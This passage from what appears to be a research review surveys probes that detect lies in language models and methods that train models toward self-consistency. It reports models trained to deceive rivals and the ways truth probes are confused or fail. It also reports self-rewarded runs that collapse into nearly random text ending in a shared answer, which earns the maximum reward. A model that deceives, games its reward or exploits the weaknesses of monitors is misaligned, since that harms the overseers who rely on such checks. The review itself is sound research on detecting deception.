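| Mistral-7B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovers the truth perfectly from Gemma's hidden states, so the 0.006 does not show that training erased or hid it there. Mistral never learned the game properly and gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The probe trained on conversations with allies still ranked the truth well in Mistral, so aliasing makes it uncertain what a probe measures but does not always reverse its scores.

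In the models whose scores reversed, the ally-only probe ranked the truth perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed only in later ones. This is consistent with these models first representing the truth and then computing a false answer from it.

The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. More importantly, the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it rather than something the model computed. In a harder version, Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived reliably in that version.

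Retraining a probe for each new condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions without changing its parameters. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording had an AUROC of 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained on another wording had 0.986. Both were 100% accurate on allies. A researcher who compared only retrained probes could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

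Success on honest examples therefore can't show that a probe detects truth. The test has to include cases where truth differs from other things the probe might be detecting, as Lu's test did for correctness and self-judgement. It also needs labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

### Probes that follow instructions

The same problem affects probes for ordinary text. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted a falsehood as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it matched the character's beliefs.

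In the first test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the second, the researchers placed both answers after the character prompt. In a third, the true answer broke an instruction that the false answer followed. For example, when the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

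| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo's method) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statements, more topics and instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes seem to treat an answer that follows instructions as a true one. The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own, and its training included questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer, so a true answer disobeyed the prompt. Its perfect score on the third test is therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on characters is better evidence that it generalises.

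Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

### Can hidden states reveal beliefs?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had raised a general objection to such probes, partly on empirical grounds. They tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe and contrast-consistent search on LLaMA-30B (described in a shorter version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*). Azaria and Mitchell's training data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. The probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated sentences.

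The other part is philosophical. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that fits the labels may have learned to detect one of these properties instead of truth.

Requiring coherence doesn't distinguish truth from popular opinion. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation are opposites. But if most Westerners believe a statement, they also disbelieve its negation, so a direction that represents their opinion also meets this requirement.

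Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. A model trained only to predict text might represent truth because doing so improves its predictions. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth because it helped them reproduce. Critics who argue that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs confuse the goal of training with the means of achieving it.

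Better training data is one proposed remedy for the confusion. Jayabahu cites work by Bürger and colleagues, who trained on both affirmative and negated statements and separated a general truth direction from one that also depends on negation. This answers the empirical criticism but not the philosophical one. In von Klinski and colleagues' comparison, the probe for true and false statements had been trained on negations and still failed to distinguish truth from obedience.

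In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the two philosophers propose four criteria for calling a representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a statement.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
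- Use: the model relies on it when choosing what to write.

Evidence is mixed on whether models represent all kinds of truth the same way. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, report that probes transfer well between most kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical statements, but fail on sycophantic lies. They suggest that models have some truth directions that apply broadly and others specific to particular subjects. If so, a model could have a general representation of truth even when a probe fails on a new kind of lie, because the probe may have missed it.

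It is harder to show that a model uses the direction a probe reads. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the hidden states of the Gemma model that deceived every rival, at most two of 1,000 answers became truthful. A larger edit changed many answers in a Qwen model, but it may have just pushed the model towards one of the two answers. A model that reverses the secret bit every time must use the bit somehow, but it may not use the direction from which a probe can read it.

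## Training a model to agree with itself

Coherence and correctness can be correlated just because easy questions produce both. Training tests the link between them more directly. If coherence itself leads a model to correct answers, as the "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" hypothesis implies, then training a model to be more coherent should make it more accurate, even without correct answers to learn from. Most researchers who have tried this used Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

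### Contrast-consistent search

An early version of the idea left the model unchanged and trained only a probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes/no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". If *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" version and *q* the probability it gives to the "No" version, training minimises the average over all questions of

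loss = (*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a confidence loss of 0.01, and two probabilities of 0.5 have a confidence loss of 0.25.

Swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the loss, so a probe could learn falsehood as easily as truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features, including ones unrelated to truth, can satisfy the same requirements. For example, a probe would have zero loss on every question if it gave "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question mentions a sport, and the reverse when it doesn't. In their experiments, the method found whichever feature was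 most prominent in the hidden states.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than consistency between two opposite answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of claims as true or false and looks for labels that predict one another. The score for a set of labelled claims is

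*U* = *α* × (sum over *i* of log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled claims)) − number of contradictions

where *xᵢ* is a claim, *yᵢ* is its label, and *P* is the probability that the model gives to that label when its prompt contains the other claims and their labels. The constant *α* sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same mathematics problem that are both labelled "true". Without this penalty, calling every claim true could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

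There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so a program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds more probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it compares the consistent alternatives and takes the one with the highest score.
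4. It keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*).

The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. The program keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step but only 2% of the time at the thousandth. This lets it move away from a poor set of labels early on, even if the first changes lower the score. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels, or put them in its prompt, and test it on new claims.

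### Two opposite labellings

A small example shows what the score can't settle.

| Statement | Labelling 1 | Labelling 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | True | False |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | False | True |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | True | False |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | False | True |

Neither labelling contains a contradiction, because each gives one capital per country. Both also follow a simple rule, since the first marks the capitals as true and the second marks the largest cities as true.

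Suppose a model can work out either rule from three of the labels and gives the fourth a probability of 0.9. With *α* = 1, both labellings score 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. A mixed labelling that marks Canberra and Toronto as true has no contradictions either, but its labels are harder to predict. If each label has a probability of 0.2, the mixed labelling scores 4 × ln 0.2 = −6.44. Coherence therefore rules out the mixed labelling, but it gives the true labelling and its exact opposite the same score.

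Prior knowledge has to break the tie. A model trained on a lot of mostly accurate text should assign high probability to the correct capitals, and to the word "True" appearing with true claims. If that lowers the probability of each label in the second labelling to 0.8, its score falls to −0.89, below that of the first labelling. A model trained mostly on text in which Sydney and Toronto were capitals would give the second labelling the higher score for the same reason. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as the source of this prior, and therefore calls the whole process semi-supervised, although the coherence step uses no labels.

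### Results against human labels

The table compares accuracy on new examples after training on labels from different sources. The reference labels come from an answer key, except for the assistant replies, where they are individual people's judgements. The results for contrast-consistent search (CCS) use its best layer and the better of its two directions. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others.

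| Task | Reference labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which assistant reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

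Five people judged which blog post in each pair was likelier to be by a man, and they were right on only 60% of the test pairs. Their labels were perfectly consistent in the sense that ICM checks, since none of them said both that post A was likelier than post B to be by a man and the reverse. Choosing one post from each pair guarantees this kind of consistency, so it isn't evidence of accuracy. ICM's labels had to meet the same requirement, and the model's advantage came from what it had already learned about how men and women write.

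Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The prompt contained only the question of which poem was better. ICM was no more accurate than guessing. "Prefer the poem with the sun in it" is a coherent rule, but nothing in the model's training made it a more likely meaning of "better" than many other rules.

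The coherence score may contribute less to the successes than the table suggests. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones, presumably by showing the model what the task looked like. A simpler method, which feeds the model's predictions back as examples and removes contradictions, closed 91–99% of the gap when they trained the model on the resulting labels.

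They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On the assistant replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem, because the program took its consistency rule from the answer key. The rule required, for instance, that four wrong answers to a question about European cities share a label. If the model recognised one of them as false, the rule gave the other three the same correct label.

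Other prominent features can mislead these methods, as they do contrast-consistent search. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added to mathematics problems a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods, including the simpler relative of ICM, lost more than 10 points of accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, all but one type of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

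### Rewarding agreement and confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes solutions with high rewards more likely. Usually the reward depends on whether the answer is right. In self-rewarded training, it depends on whether the answer matches the majority of the model's own answers, or on how confident the model was while writing it.

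One such measure of confidence is self-certainty. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens with probabilities *p*(*v*), it is

−(1/*V*) × sum over *v* of ln(*V* × *p*(*v*))

averaged over the solution. It is zero if all tokens are equally likely. With only two tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why a majority reward strengthens whatever the model already favours. If the majority answer has probability *p*, the best possible response to one round of rewards raises it to

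*p* × e^(1/*β*) / (*p* × e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*)

where a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its previous version. With *β* = 1, an answer that starts at 0.40 goes to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. Real training moves more slowly, but the formula is the same whether the majority answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney". If there are only two possible answers, *Co-RL* (2026) proves that the tipping point is one half. The right answer becomes more likely if it starts above 50% and less likely if it starts below.

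This analysis treats each question separately, so it predicts that training can make single answers at most as accurate as the model's original majority vote. Training on many questions at once can do better or much worse.

### Early gains and collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority answer among its 32 solutions to each problem. On two of three training sets, its best accuracy on new problems was about the same as when it was rewarded for correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy also rose at first, roughly doubling, but it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the maximum reward because all 32 answers agreed.

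He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different rewards. They tuned the settings for each, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a solution produced very short solutions, because multiplying fewer probabilities gives a larger number, while rewarding low uncertainty per token produced repetition. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programming, where four confidence rewards helped early but risked reinforcing wrong solutions later.

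*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to zero.

When researchers raised agreement and confidence directly in these runs, the two stopped predicting correctness, so coherence isn't enough to produce right answers. A correlation couldn't have shown this, because it describes agreement and confidence only as they arise in a model that wasn't trained to have them.

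### Training that avoids collapse

Training is much less likely to collapse on small sets of problems. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes and never saw collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but always did with 512 or more. With few problems, the model soon agrees with itself on all of them and has little left to learn, so its parameters change less. This may be why self-rewarded training often works when researchers apply it to a small test set just before the model answers it.

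Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse on DAPO by training on fixed majority answers from the original model. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. They could also stop training at the peak, using a small set of problems with known answers to find it, but the method was meant to work without such outside information.

Lu and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method, SIF, sorts each solution's tokens by certainty and compares solutions at several points in that ranking, from most to least certain. A solution earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others, so a few very confident passages aren't enough. The table gives average accuracy over 12 sets of mathematics and science questions.

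| Model | Before training | Self-certainty, best point in training | SIF, end of training | Correct answers as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF kept its gains to the end of training, though a longer run might still collapse. The improvement on Llama was small. Rahman, Shen and colleagues also found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) that Llama models benefited less than Qwen models from rewards that don't use correct answers. A Llama model did improve under such rewards after they trained it on more mathematical text and worked reasoning, which suggests that the difference comes from what the models already know.

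Self-judgement can be a more robust reward than agreement if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues had a model solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, then check its own solutions. Its checks became less accurate around step 200, as it found wrong solutions that passed them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

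### What causes the gains and the collapse

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests whether wrong majority answers cause the collapse. Performance rose and then fell as usual when the model trained on all the majority answers, but stayed stable when the wrong ones were removed. This is good evidence that the errors cause the collapse, although removing them also removes many of the hardest problems, and Shafayat and colleagues found that training on easier problems also delays the collapse.

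Rewarding wrong answers doesn't always reduce a model's accuracy, however. For example, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the answers it was rewarded for were right, yet its accuracy on other competition problems had improved. Qwen models are also known to improve with rewards unrelated to correctness. An early gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the answers the runs agreed on were correct.

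Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how a model can learn from labels that are often wrong. Each training step adds up the parameter changes computed from many problems and applies the total. If errors on different problems push the parameters in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. The sum of 100 equal-sized pushes in unrelated directions is only about 10 times as large as one push, compared with 100 times if they all point the same way.

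To test this, they marked solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base as right or wrong, corrupted some of the marks, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change to the model and the change that correct marks would produce. When they flipped 20% of the marks at random, the similarity was about 1. When they instead flipped 20% by a common rule, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, it fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped this way, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model away from the right answers. Majority votes gave a similarity of about 1, as random errors did. Self-rewarded training therefore depends on the same condition as the argument from agreeing witnesses, that errors are scattered rather than shared.

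The collapse seems to begin when the model's wrong answers stop scattering. Training rewards a habit such as favouring one number as the final answer on every problem, but it rewards what the model learns about a particular problem only on that problem. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), removing such a shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and adding it back caused one. This would explain why Shafayat's model gave the same answer to almost every problem, and why small training sets are safe from collapse.

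Even before any collapse, a model learns more when it is rewarded for matching correct answers than for matching its own majority vote. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 points with majority votes and by 26 with correct answers. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes, but to 84.5% with correct answers. Training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting.
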